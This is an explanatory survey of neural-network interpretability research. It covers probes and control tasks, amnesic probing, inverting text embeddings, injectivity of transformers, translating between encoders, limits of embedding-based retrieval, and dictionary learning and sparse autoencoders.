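*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for a baseline but objects that a control task isn't much like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. The paper also argues that probes should measure how easily information can be extracted from a vector, since a vector computed from a sentence cannot contain more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does.

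*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case in which selectivity was misleading. Its probe gets the labels by prompting the language model itself, and other tests indicated that the probe learned little itself. Yet it scored 74.5 percent on the random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, making it the least selective probe in the comparison. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on a control task depends only on the probe. It also depends on the vector, which has to supply the word's identity. Selectivity is therefore safest for comparing similar probes on the same vectors.

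### Present but unused

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information is present. A network can carry information in a vector without using it, as in the earlier example with a weight of zero. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing it from the vector and checking whether the network got worse at its own task.

They started with a linear probe and deleted the direction it had found. In the two-number example, that means removing (1, −1) from every vector:

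| Sentence | Tense | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat slept | past | (0.9, 0.4) | (0.65, 0.65) |
| She walked home | past | (0.1, −0.6) | (−0.25, −0.25) |
| The cat sleeps | present | (0.2, 0.7) | (0.45, 0.45) |
| She walks home | present | (−0.4, −0.3) | (−0.35, −0.35) |

The probe now gives all four sentences a score of 0, and no other linear probe can sort them all correctly. In a vector of several hundred numbers, a new probe will often find the property again along another direction. Elazar and colleagues therefore kept training probes and deleting directions until a new probe did no better than guessing.

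The network was BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. Deleting any directions from a vector damages it, regardless of what they represent, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The last three columns show the percentage of missing words that BERT filled in correctly.

| Property removed | Guessing the property | Probe accuracy | Nothing removed | Property removed | Random directions removed |
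|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 31.8 | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name (person, place and so on) | 86.1 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |

Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance to BERT. The probes were about equally accurate for parts of speech and for the starts of phrases, but removing part of speech lowered BERT's score by 24 points, while removing the starts of phrases lowered it by less than one. A probe's margin over guessing didn't predict the damage either. The probe for names beat guessing by less than 5 points, yet removing that information did far more harm than removing the starts of phrases.

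The errors also reflected which property had been removed. Without part-of-speech information, BERT often predicted nouns and verbs where small grammatical words belonged, such as "rotate" for "and" and "say" for "of". Its accuracy fell from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns, probably because knowing that a word is a noun still leaves thousands of candidates.

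Elazar and colleagues discuss several limits of the method. It removes only what a linear probe can find, and when they applied it to an early layer, later layers sometimes recovered the property. It can also remove other information that is correlated with the property. For grammatical relations between words, the procedure deleted so many directions that BERT's accuracy fell to 4.7 percent. Deleting random directions had the same effect, so the test couldn't show whether BERT used those relations.

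A property can also matter in one layer and not in another. The results in the table come from BERT's last layer, just before it predicts a word. Removing information about phrase starts from some of the middle layers hurt its predictions more, which suggests that BERT uses the information there and that what remains in the last layer is largely left over.

### Probes on current language models

Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) builds one from random part-of-speech labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, presents them as the baseline for judging a probe. Researchers need different controls for properties other than grammar, because a probe's easiest shortcut may have nothing to do with the identity of the input word.

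*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using hidden states from a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Copying one of these states into another run of the model sometimes recovers the answer, and the probe has to predict whether it will. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do fairly well just by detecting how far along the chain a state came from.

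One control gives all the states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by recovering the position. A stricter control keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position. Early positions still have more successes after the shuffle, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use position to predict them, but it can't learn what distinguishes a successful state from a failed one at the same position.

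The study scores each probe by how often it ranks a successful state above a failed one, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe 1. At the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes beat their controls trained on shuffled labels, by an average of 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. The probes were therefore detecting something in the vectors besides position. Shuffling labels cannot show whether the model itself relies on the directions the probes found, because it changes only the probes' training, not the model's activations.

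## Recovering a text from its embedding

A text embedding, the modern form of the sentence vector, is a list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers. Search systems store one for every document. Short texts can be recovered from their embeddings, but some organisations assume that nobody can read the numbers, so they keep the embeddings in an outside database and withhold only the texts.

### Guess, embed, compare, correct

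Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, considered an attacker who has a stolen embedding e and can run the encoder φ that produced it, but cannot see inside the encoder. The attacker wants the text whose own embedding is most similar to e:

recovered text = the x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

An attacker can't try every possible text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁴⁴ strings of 32 tokens. Morris and colleagues therefore trained one language model to guess the text from its embedding, and a second to correct the guess. The corrector receives the target embedding, the embedding of the current guess, the difference between the two embeddings, and the words of the guess, and it writes a new guess. The attacker then embeds the new guess and runs the corrector again.

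One example is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first guess was about an artist born on 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its embedding had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the original sentence's. The second guess had the right year and profession but the wrong day and town, and its similarity was 0.99. The third guess was correct except for a missing comma, and the fourth matched the original exactly.

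The encoder was GTR-base, which represents a text as 768 numbers. For 32-token passages from Wikipedia, the first guess was never exactly right. Fifty rounds of correction recovered 40.6 percent of the passages exactly, and keeping several candidates at each round instead of one raised this to 92.0 percent. Most of the gain came from giving the corrector the embedding of each guess. In a separate test, a corrector without this feedback reached 4.2 percent, compared with 52.0 percent with it. The method did about as well starting from random tokens as from the first model's guess.

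So the embedding nearly always singles out its text, but it takes a long search to get the text out.

### Longer texts, noise and newer encoders

Exact recovery falls quickly as texts get longer. Morris and colleagues used embeddings from text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI encoder of the time, to recover exactly 60.9 percent of texts averaging 32 tokens and 8.0 percent of texts averaging 81, although the longer reconstructions still had most of the right words. Even short texts can contain sensitive information. They also tested the method on hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with the patients' names replaced by invented ones, and it recovered 26 percent of the notes exactly and 89 percent of the full names.

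Adding random noise to an embedding partly protects the text from being recovered. GTR's embeddings have length 1, so each of their 768 numbers is typically about 0.04 in size. Adding noise of about 0.01 to each number reduced search quality by about 2 percent, but cut the BLEU score of the reconstructions to 13 percent of its original value. Noise of 0.1 ruined both search and reconstruction.

Noise of 0.01 hurts text recovery but not document search, because recovering the exact text takes more precision. In 768 dimensions, that noise has a total length of 0.01 × √768, or about 0.28, which leaves a cosine of about 0.96 with the original vector. That is usually close enough to find the right document. But the guess with Nabo Gass's wrong birthday already had a cosine of 0.99, so the differences that guide the last corrections are smaller than the noise. An attacker who trained on noisy embeddings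 might do better than Morris and colleagues, who trained their models on clean ones.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, ran the same method on newer commercial encoders, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 24.5 percent of general instructions from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 18.5 percent from Mistral's encoder and 11.1 percent from GTR-base. We can't compare these figures directly with the 92 percent, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction, kept a single candidate and used different texts. The OpenAI figure was 47.4 percent for health-related instructions, many of which open with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" that may have made them easier to guess.

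Later attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which works from a few leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, which needs no leaked examples and has an ordinary language model propose candidate sentences. Every reconstruction attack the paper compares still requires either access to the encoder or leaked texts with their embeddings.

### When two prompts could share a vector

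Exact recovery is possible only if the map from texts to vectors is injective, or one-to-one, meaning that different texts have different vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves this for transformers that predict the next token. The theorem concerns the residual stream at the last token after the final layer, the vector from which the model computes its logits.

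Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the final vector for prompt s when the model has weights θ. The squared distance between the two vectors is

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. Each part of the transformer is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means, roughly, that a power series describes it near every point. A function of this kind is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. A polynomial in one variable behaves the same way, since it has finitely many roots unless it is zero throughout.

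Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights at which the two prompts do not collide, so h cannot be zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of producing a collision. The researchers also show that a step of gradient descent almost never maps a region with volume to one without volume, so the probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of training steps.

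The proof assumes random starting weights and smooth activation functions, which excludes rectified linear neurons because their activation function has a sharp corner. It also assumes exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. Llama-3.1-8B's final vector has 65,536 bits, too few to give every string of 4,000 tokens its own vector, and the model accepts much longer prompts. Some strings must therefore share a vector in practice, though the ones that do may all be gibberish.

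Nikolaou and colleagues tested ordinary text and found no two prompts with the same final vector. In each of six models, they compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They counted vectors less than one millionth apart as a collision, and the closest two in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, added every possible next token to each, and compared some 343 billion pairs, again finding no collisions.

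An algorithm called SIPIT rebuilds prompts from hidden states. It needs the model's weights and the states at every position in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then uses that token to find the second in the same way, and so on. At worst it tries the whole vocabulary once per position, but in practice it uses gradients to find the right token much sooner. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without an error, taking 28 seconds each on average. Ten of the prompts were random strings, so the algorithm was not relying on knowledge of English.

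However, SIPIT used 20 vectors to recover 20 tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues leave recovering a text from only the final vector to future work. Badger counts a model as invertible only if somebody can find a working inverse, and by that standard an ordinary language model's final vector isn't invertible yet.

### A code that the next component cannot read

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing." That may be true, but the presence of the information is little evidence of what a network has computed, because their theorem already holds for random weights, before the network has learned anything.

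A simple code shows how little a one-to-one map guarantees. Replace each letter with two digits, so that a is 01, b is 02 and so on, and write the digits after a decimal point:

| Word | Code |
|---|---|
| car | 0.030118 |
| cat | 0.030120 |
| van | 0.220114 |

Suppose a code turns each word's letters into a unique number, so anyone who knows the code can recover the word. A neuron that should respond to vehicles can multiply this number by a weight and compare the result with a threshold. But the number for "cat" lies between those for "car" and "van", so no weight and threshold can separate both vehicle words from "cat". The neuron's network would first have to decode the letters and then learn what the words mean. A translation encoder is useful because it has already done much of that work for the decoder.

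### Translating one encoder's vectors into another's

Separately trained encoders give the same text quite different vectors. The cosine between the GTR and IBM Granite embeddings of the same passage is about zero on average. But the two sets of vectors could differ by little more than a rotation, and so arrange the texts in the same pattern.

If two sets of embeddings have matching patterns of distances between their vectors, someone could align them without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. For example, suppose two unlabelled maps show the same three towns, which are 3, 4 and 5 kilometres apart. We can match the towns by their distances alone, even if one map is rotated, but we couldn't if all the distances were equal.

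Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with a method called vec2vec. They gave it a million embeddings from each of two encoders, computed from different passages, so that no text appeared in both sets. Small networks carry each encoder's vectors into a shared space and out into the other encoder's space. Training pushes them towards three goals:

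- A vector translated there and back should return to where it started.
- Distances between vectors should survive translation.
- A second network, trained to spot translations, should fail to tell them from real embeddings.

At no point does training compare a translation with the correct answer.

Across five text encoders, the translated vectors had cosine similarities of 0.74 to 0.92 with the vectors that the target encoder gave the same texts. The right vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates between 82 and 100 percent of the time. Three of the encoders descend from BERT, and their vectors could mostly be matched without translation, so pairs with different ancestry provide stronger evidence. Translating from Granite to GTR raised the matching rate from 0 to 99 percent.

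These encoders therefore share much of their geometry. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), explains the underlying assumption that two sentences, such as "I love your dog" and "I love my cat", should be about as similar in one encoder as in another. This is weaker than a universal code for thoughts. All five encoders learned to place related texts near each other, so some agreement is expected. The agreement was much poorer on texts unlike the training passages. On hospital records, the right match ranked first only 1 to 60 percent of the time for encoders of different ancestry. With CLIP, an encoder trained on images as well as text, the range was 0 to 72 percent.

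The method was also fragile. Jha and colleagues had to train from several random starts and keep the best result. In one test, reducing one encoder's share from a million embeddings to 50,000 lowered the matching rate from 92 to 81 percent. With only 10,000, the rate fell to 1 percent.

The shared part also seems too coarse to preserve exact wording. Even in the best case, translated embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to their targets, which puts them further off than the noise that made Morris's method fail. When Jha and colleagues ran a different inversion method on translated embeddings of 50 company emails, a language model judged that up to 80 percent of the reconstructions revealed something about the original. But the reconstruction of an email to John about the day's trades mentioned only "future transactions" and a "John G".

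### What a dot product cannot select

An embedding-based search engine ranks documents without reconstructing their text. It multiplies each number in the query's vector by the corresponding number in a document's vector, adds the products to get a dot product, and returns the k documents with the highest dot products. The search can return the wrong documents even when every vector identifies its document perfectly.

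Suppose each vector is a single number, and three documents have the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1, and a negative query reverses that order. Document 2 is in the top two either way, so no query can return documents 1 and 3 as its top two results.

In *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved a general limit of this kind. Suppose all vectors have length 1 and d dimensions, and for every set of k documents some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ above each document outside it. Given two different sets, let i be a document only in the first and j a document only in the second. The first set's query must score i at least 2γ above j, and the second's must score j at least 2γ above i. Nearby queries give nearly the same scores, so these two queries must be at least 2γ apart.

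Now draw a ball of radius γ around every query. The balls don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so there is room for at most (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ of them. With n documents there are C(n, k) possible sets, each needing its own query, so

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

For a million documents and γ = 0.1, the formula requires at least 12 dimensions for all pairs, 52 for all sets of ten and 425 for all sets of 100.

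The last figure makes dimension look like a bigger problem than it is. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that the best possible γ is about 1/(2√k), however many dimensions there are. For sets of 100 that is 0.05, so no embedding of any size could reach 0.1. They also proved that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to get close to the best γ, so the number needed grows very slowly with the size of the collection. If any positive gap is acceptable, about 2k dimensions are enough for any number of documents, but the coordinates may then need unlimited precision.

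Weller and colleagues also built a test set, LIMIT, of 50,000 short descriptions of people and what they like. Its 1,000 queries have the form "Who likes X?", and each has exactly two correct descriptions. All the correct descriptions are of the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly every pair of them. A smaller version contains only those 46 descriptions. The table gives the percentage of correct descriptions that each system found.

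| System | Numbers per vector | In the top 100 of 50,000 | In the top 2 of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8 | 83.5 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | no embedding | 93.6 | 97.8 |

Keyword search does well because the query and the description use the same word. When Weller and colleagues replaced the words for the liked things with synonyms in the smaller version, keyword search's score fell by almost 90 percent.

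The low scores don't follow from the theorem, though. When Weller and colleagues dropped the encoder and adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough to retrieve every pair of the 46 documents correctly. Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, kept real encoders' document vectors and calculated a good query vector for each question. On nearly all of 20 datasets, including LIMIT, these query vectors could find more than 95 percent of the right documents. Yet when they trained a Qwen3 encoder on some of LIMIT's questions, it learned those perfectly but found only 6.8 percent of the right documents for the rest. The encoder had not learned to turn new questions into good query vectors, even though such vectors existed.

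Other tasks do reach the limit itself. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) proves that for certain patterns of relevance, the dimension of a single vector must grow exponentially with the size of the task, while a system with several vectors per document needs far fewer numbers.

This is consistent with the recovery of texts from embeddings, because a dot product can extract much less from an embedding than Morris's method can. In the three-document example, a component that computed (x − 2)² from each document's number x would get 1, 0 and 1, so it could pick out documents 1 and 3 together. Morris's method passes the embedding through whole networks and checks each guess against the encoder, so it can use differences that one weighted sum cannot separate.

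## Splitting an image captioner's vector into parts

In an undated blog post, *Decoding The Thought Vector*, Gabriel Goh proposed that a thought vector is the sum of a few directions, each with its own meaning. The vector for a photograph might consist of "man", "short hair" and "sunglasses". Goh tested the idea on a network that redraws photographs of faces and on one that writes captions for pictures. Most of the parts made sense, but the captions often left some of them out or joined them in unexpected ways. *Learning and Evaluating Sparse Interpretable Sentence Embeddings* (2018), which applied similar methods to sentences, dates the post to 2016. Researchers now split up the activations of large language models in much the same way, and they disagree about how far the resulting parts reflect the model itself.

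### The smile vector

The face network is an autoencoder. Its encoder turns a photograph into a vector, and its decoder redraws the photograph from that vector. To find a direction for smiling, Goh takes a few photographs of smiling people and averages their vectors. The decoder draws this average as a generic, vaguely feminine face with a grey background and an exaggerated, toothy grin. Adding this "smile vector" to the vector of any other face makes the decoder draw that face smiling.

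The name comes from White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, who also subtracted the average of the unsmiling faces:

smile vector = average of smiling faces − average of unsmiling faces

The subtraction removes what the two groups have in common, but it keeps every difference between them, including those that have nothing to do with smiling. In the collection of celebrity photographs that White used, 17 percent of the pictures showed smiling men, 31 percent smiling women, 25 percent unsmiling men and 27 percent unsmiling women. Men therefore made up about 35 percent of the smiling faces and 48 percent of the unsmiling ones. Suppose that a smile adds a direction s to a face's vector and being a man adds a direction m. The formula then gives

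smile vector = s + (0.35 − 0.48)m = s − 0.13m

White saw in the altered photographs that subtracting this vector removes a smile but also makes the face slightly more male. White solved this by repeating some of the photographs until the groups were balanced. A direction for blur had a similar flaw. People had tended to label dark pictures as blurry, so removing the blur also brightened the picture. White fixed this by blurring a set of pictures with a program and comparing them with the originals.

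*Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2015) had already used differences between averages to add eyeglasses and fringes to faces. It found that the direction for being a man was mixed up with the direction for having a moustache. A direction computed this way represents whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, which may be more than their labels suggest.

### Fitting more directions than numbers

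Goh's next step was to suppose that the whole vector is a sum of such directions:

v = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

The directions d are the same for every input, but the weights a vary, and nearly all of them are zero. Goh compares this to a tagging system, in which each picture gets a few tags from a long list and each tag has a strength.

If a vector is a weighted sum of known directions at right angles to each other, its dot product with each direction gives that direction's weight. The number 7 could be the sum of 3 and 4 or of 2 and 5, but the vector (3, 4) can be built from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) only by adding three of the first and four of the second.

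A vector of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, and a vector of a thousand numbers has room for a thousand. More directions fit if the angles don't have to be exactly 90 degrees, which researchers call superposition. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to Goh's post and to work on word embeddings. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks can learn superposition. One of their networks had to compress five input numbers into a vector of two and then reproduce all five. When the inputs were usually nonzero, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and ignored the rest. When each input was zero 80 percent of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, with directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

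We can see from the pentagon why the inputs have to be mostly zero. Three of its neighbouring corners are

A = (1, 0), B = (0.31, 0.95), C = (−0.81, 0.59)

If only A is present, the vector is (1, 0), and A fits it better than any other corner. If A and C are both present, the vector is (0.19, 0.59), which is the same as 0.62 × B, so the next component receives the same input for "A and C" as for a weak B. This ambiguity does little harm if A and C rarely occur together.

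Longer vectors leave much more room, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the length. What limits the network is how many of them are present at once. Elhage and colleagues cite a result from the mathematics of compressed sensing: recovering k active parts out of n possible ones takes a vector whose length is at least proportional to

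k × log(n / k)

This comes to about 170 for 20 active parts out of 100,000, and about 4,600 for 1,000 active parts, each multiplied by some constant.

### Learning the directions

Nobody gives the network a list of tags, so Goh had to find the directions and the weights together. This is known as dictionary learning. The method collects the vectors for many training pictures and looks for a set of directions that minimises

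sum over all pictures of ‖v − (a₁d₁ + … + aₙdₙ)‖²

while allowing each picture only a few nonzero weights. Goh used an algorithm called K-SVD, which alternates between two steps. It holds the directions fixed and finds a few good weights for each picture, then adjusts the directions to reduce the error that remains. To split up a new vector, a second program picks the direction that best matches it, subtracts that part, picks the best match for what is left, and so on up to the limit.

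The limit on the number of parts does a lot of the work. Suppose the dictionary contains three directions, which we might label "woman", "cat" and "woman holding a cat":

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1), d₃ = (0.7, 0.7)

The vector (0.7, 0.7) can be written in either of these ways, among others:

(0.7, 0.7) = 0.7 × d₁ + 0.7 × d₂

(0.7, 0.7) = 1 × d₃

Both sums are correct. A program looking for the shortest list will choose the second and report one part instead of two. The vector is the same either way, so this choice depends on the assumption that vectors have few parts. How we write the sum also doesn't affect what the network's next component computes. A neuron with the weights (1, 0) will compute 0.7 from this vector and respond to the woman, even though "woman" is not on the shorter list.

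### Faces in pieces

On the faces, the method found directions for the angle of the head, lighting, facial hair, accessories and expressions. It also found some less expected ones, including several for the shape of the face and many for the forehead and hair. Adding one of these directions to another face's vector changed that feature in the redrawn picture. Goh could also use a direction to search the photographs, for example to find people in sunglasses or faces lit strongly from the front.

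With only the best-matching directions, the decoder produced a generic face, and further directions added the details that made the person recognisable. The same directions recurred across many faces with the same effects, which is good evidence of structure. Goh also added the directions to the vector and ran the decoder on the result, which gives evidence that the decoder uses them. But Goh chose the examples and labelled the directions by eye, so we can't tell what share of the directions in the dictionary make sense.

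### What the captioner's decoder adds

The second network, NeuralTalk2, follows Hinton's scheme for pictures, with an image-recognition network as the encoder and a caption-writing network as the decoder. Goh split each of four pictures' vectors into a few parts. To see what a part meant, he gave the decoder only that part's direction and collected the captions it produced. He also looked at other pictures whose vectors contained that part.

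| Picture | Parts of its vector | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| A woman holding a dog | dog; holding a cat; woman with cake; woman at counter | "a woman is holding a cat in a kitchen" |
| People with umbrellas | black-and-white photo; man with umbrella | "a couple of people walking down a street holding umbrellas" |
| Toy figures and a keyboard | keyboard; skateboarder | "a group of four different types of computer equipment" |
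| A man in a tie, with a knife | scissors; tie | "a man in a suit and tie standing in a room" |

For the umbrella picture, Goh left out two further parts with small weights because they were mistakes.

In the first picture, "holding a cat" is a single direction, though we might have expected separate directions for "holding" and "cat", since they are separate words in English. The vector also had a part for "dog", but the decoder still wrote "cat". The direction's label comes partly from the decoder's words, and the decoder has to name an animal to finish the sentence, so the direction may stand for something less specific, such as a small animal in somebody's arms.

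A caption can leave out things that its vector contains, so we can't tell from the caption alone what the encoder missed. For the third picture, the vector contained something for the toy figures, although the nearest direction in the dictionary was one for skateboarders. The decoder wrote about the computer equipment and left the figures out. Goh suggests that it could not combine a keyboard with skateboarders. For the fourth picture, the vector represented the knife as scissors, and the decoder left it out too.

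Goh then made vectors that did not come from any picture. When Goh added a direction for "statue" to one for a man on a snowboard, the decoder wrote "a statue of a man riding a horse", rather than the statue of a man on a snowboard that might be expected. The horse came from the decoder's weights, which had been shaped by captions in which statues of riders have horses. The meaning of a sum therefore depended on the decoder as well as on the directions Goh added.

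When Goh mixed the vectors of two unrelated sentences and shifted the weight from one to the other, the output tended to jump between the sentences instead of changing gradually. Some directions modified whatever they were added to. One put "a group of" in front of things. A similar one seemed to count up to four, but it also turned "airplanes" into "knives", which Goh could not explain.

The post ends with questions about whether the structure comes from the training data or the design of the network, and whether a sum of a few directions only approximates how the network represents things. Much of the later research is about these questions.

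### Sparse autoencoders

K-SVD becomes slow with billions of vectors, so researchers who study language models mostly use a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as a weighted sum of directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a version with two steps. The first computes a weight for each direction i from the activation vector x, and the second rebuilds the vector:

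fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so a direction is either absent or present with a positive weight. Researchers call each direction, together with the rule for computing its weight, a feature. Training adjusts the w's, the d's and the constants to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to zero. For the vector (0.7, 0.7) in our example, the second term is 1.4λ if the autoencoder uses "woman" plus "cat", but only λ if it uses "woman holding a cat". Training will therefore favour the single feature if the autoencoder has room for it.

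Bricken and colleagues also chose such a simple tool because a more powerful one might find structure in the activations that the model itself could not extract. One weighted sum followed by a ReLU is about as much as a layer of the model could compute.

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied a very small transformer with one layer of 512 neurons and learned 4,096 features from its activations. One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98 percent of those on which it was strongly active. Removing the feature from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No single neuron responded specifically to Arabic script, and the closest match responded to a mixture of non-English languages. A second transformer, trained from different random weights, had a very similar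 feature.

One of the researchers rated how well features and neurons could be explained, without knowing which were which. The median rating was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, with anything above 8 counting as fairly clear. However, the features didn't capture everything the layer contributed. When the researchers replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model lost 21 percent of the benefit it got from that layer.

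Researchers soon applied the method to much larger models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported features in models with billions of parameters that responded to the same concept, such as uniqueness, in many languages. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, including Goh and Sutskever, trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Their design, TopK, replaces the penalty with a rule that keeps a fixed number of the largest weights and sets the others to zero.

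Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model is really composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". A few months later, Anthropic reported that its researchers still had no clear evidence that they had found the "true features". In small networks that recognise handwritten digits, they had hoped that the reconstruction error would start to fall more slowly once the dictionary had enough features, which would have suggested how many parts the networks naturally have. They saw no such point.

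### Random networks and random directions

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A separate language model explained each feature from examples, then used the explanation to judge where the feature would be active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. If features reflect what a model has learned, the random networks should have had worse ones.

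The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding. Giving "cat" the same vector each time was apparently enough to keep the scores well above chance. Each token is rare in ordinary text, so the input is already sparse, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. A feature that responds only to "cat" is easy to explain, even if the network has learned nothing about cats. The untrained sentence encoders in Conneau's experiments did well on probes for a similar reason.

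The features did differ in content. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as we would expect if they stood for more abstract things. In the random models, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every layer, as Bricken and colleagues had also found in their small transformer after shuffling its weights. The objection is therefore strongest against the scores, which measure how easy a feature is to explain but not how abstract it is.

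Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the directions never moved from their random starting points. In another, they could move only slightly, and in a third the rules that determine when each feature is active stayed random. On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, these restricted autoencoders came close to the normal ones:

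| Test | Normal autoencoder | Partly random autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Ease of explanation | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting properties from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The version with slight movement is less random than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which still allows a cosine of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to it. Gemma's activations have 2,304 numbers, and two random directions in a space with that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the autoencoder could learn quite a lot within the limit. Even so, high scores on these tests are hard to treat as proof that an autoencoder has found the directions the model uses.

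Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data. Each vector had 100 numbers and was the sum of about 20 of 3,200 known directions. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four autoencoder designs all explained about 71 percent of the variation in the vectors. Three of the designs found only 7 to 9 percent of the true directions, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43 percent. When all the directions were equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent and the other three found almost none.

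Korznikov and colleagues set all four designs to use about 20 parts per vector, the correct number on average. They attribute TopK's near-perfect result to its strict limit on the number of parts, which leaves less room to rebuild the vectors from the wrong directions. But the limit has to be about right. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK recovered 98.4 percent of the directions when it could keep 20 parts and 23.4 percent when it could keep 50. Nobody knows what the right number is for a language model, or whether there is one.

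In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined SAEBench, the standard set of tests for sparse autoencoders, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures. At some settings, both gave lower scores the longer an autoencoder trained. The most reliable measure trains probes on features across 113 datasets, but even it could not always separate variants of the same design. On several measures, which of four similar variants scored best depended on the random starting weights.

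This noise doesn't account for the results with random directions. Repeating the explanation test on a single autoencoder changed its score so little that a difference of 0.016 would usually be meaningful. The normal autoencoder's lead of 0.03 is therefore probably real, but small.

### Features that split, disappear or change

A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several. In one of their larger dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found more than a hundred features that mainly responded to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing. There may be no single correct level of detail for dividing activations into features.

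A feature can also be inactive when the thing it stands for is present. In our example, the dictionary has features for "cat" and "woman holding a cat". When the second is active, the first adds nothing to the reconstruction, so the penalty pushes it to zero. Someone looking only at the "cat" feature would conclude that there was no cat. Researchers call this absorption. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature is not evidence that the information is missing from the vector.

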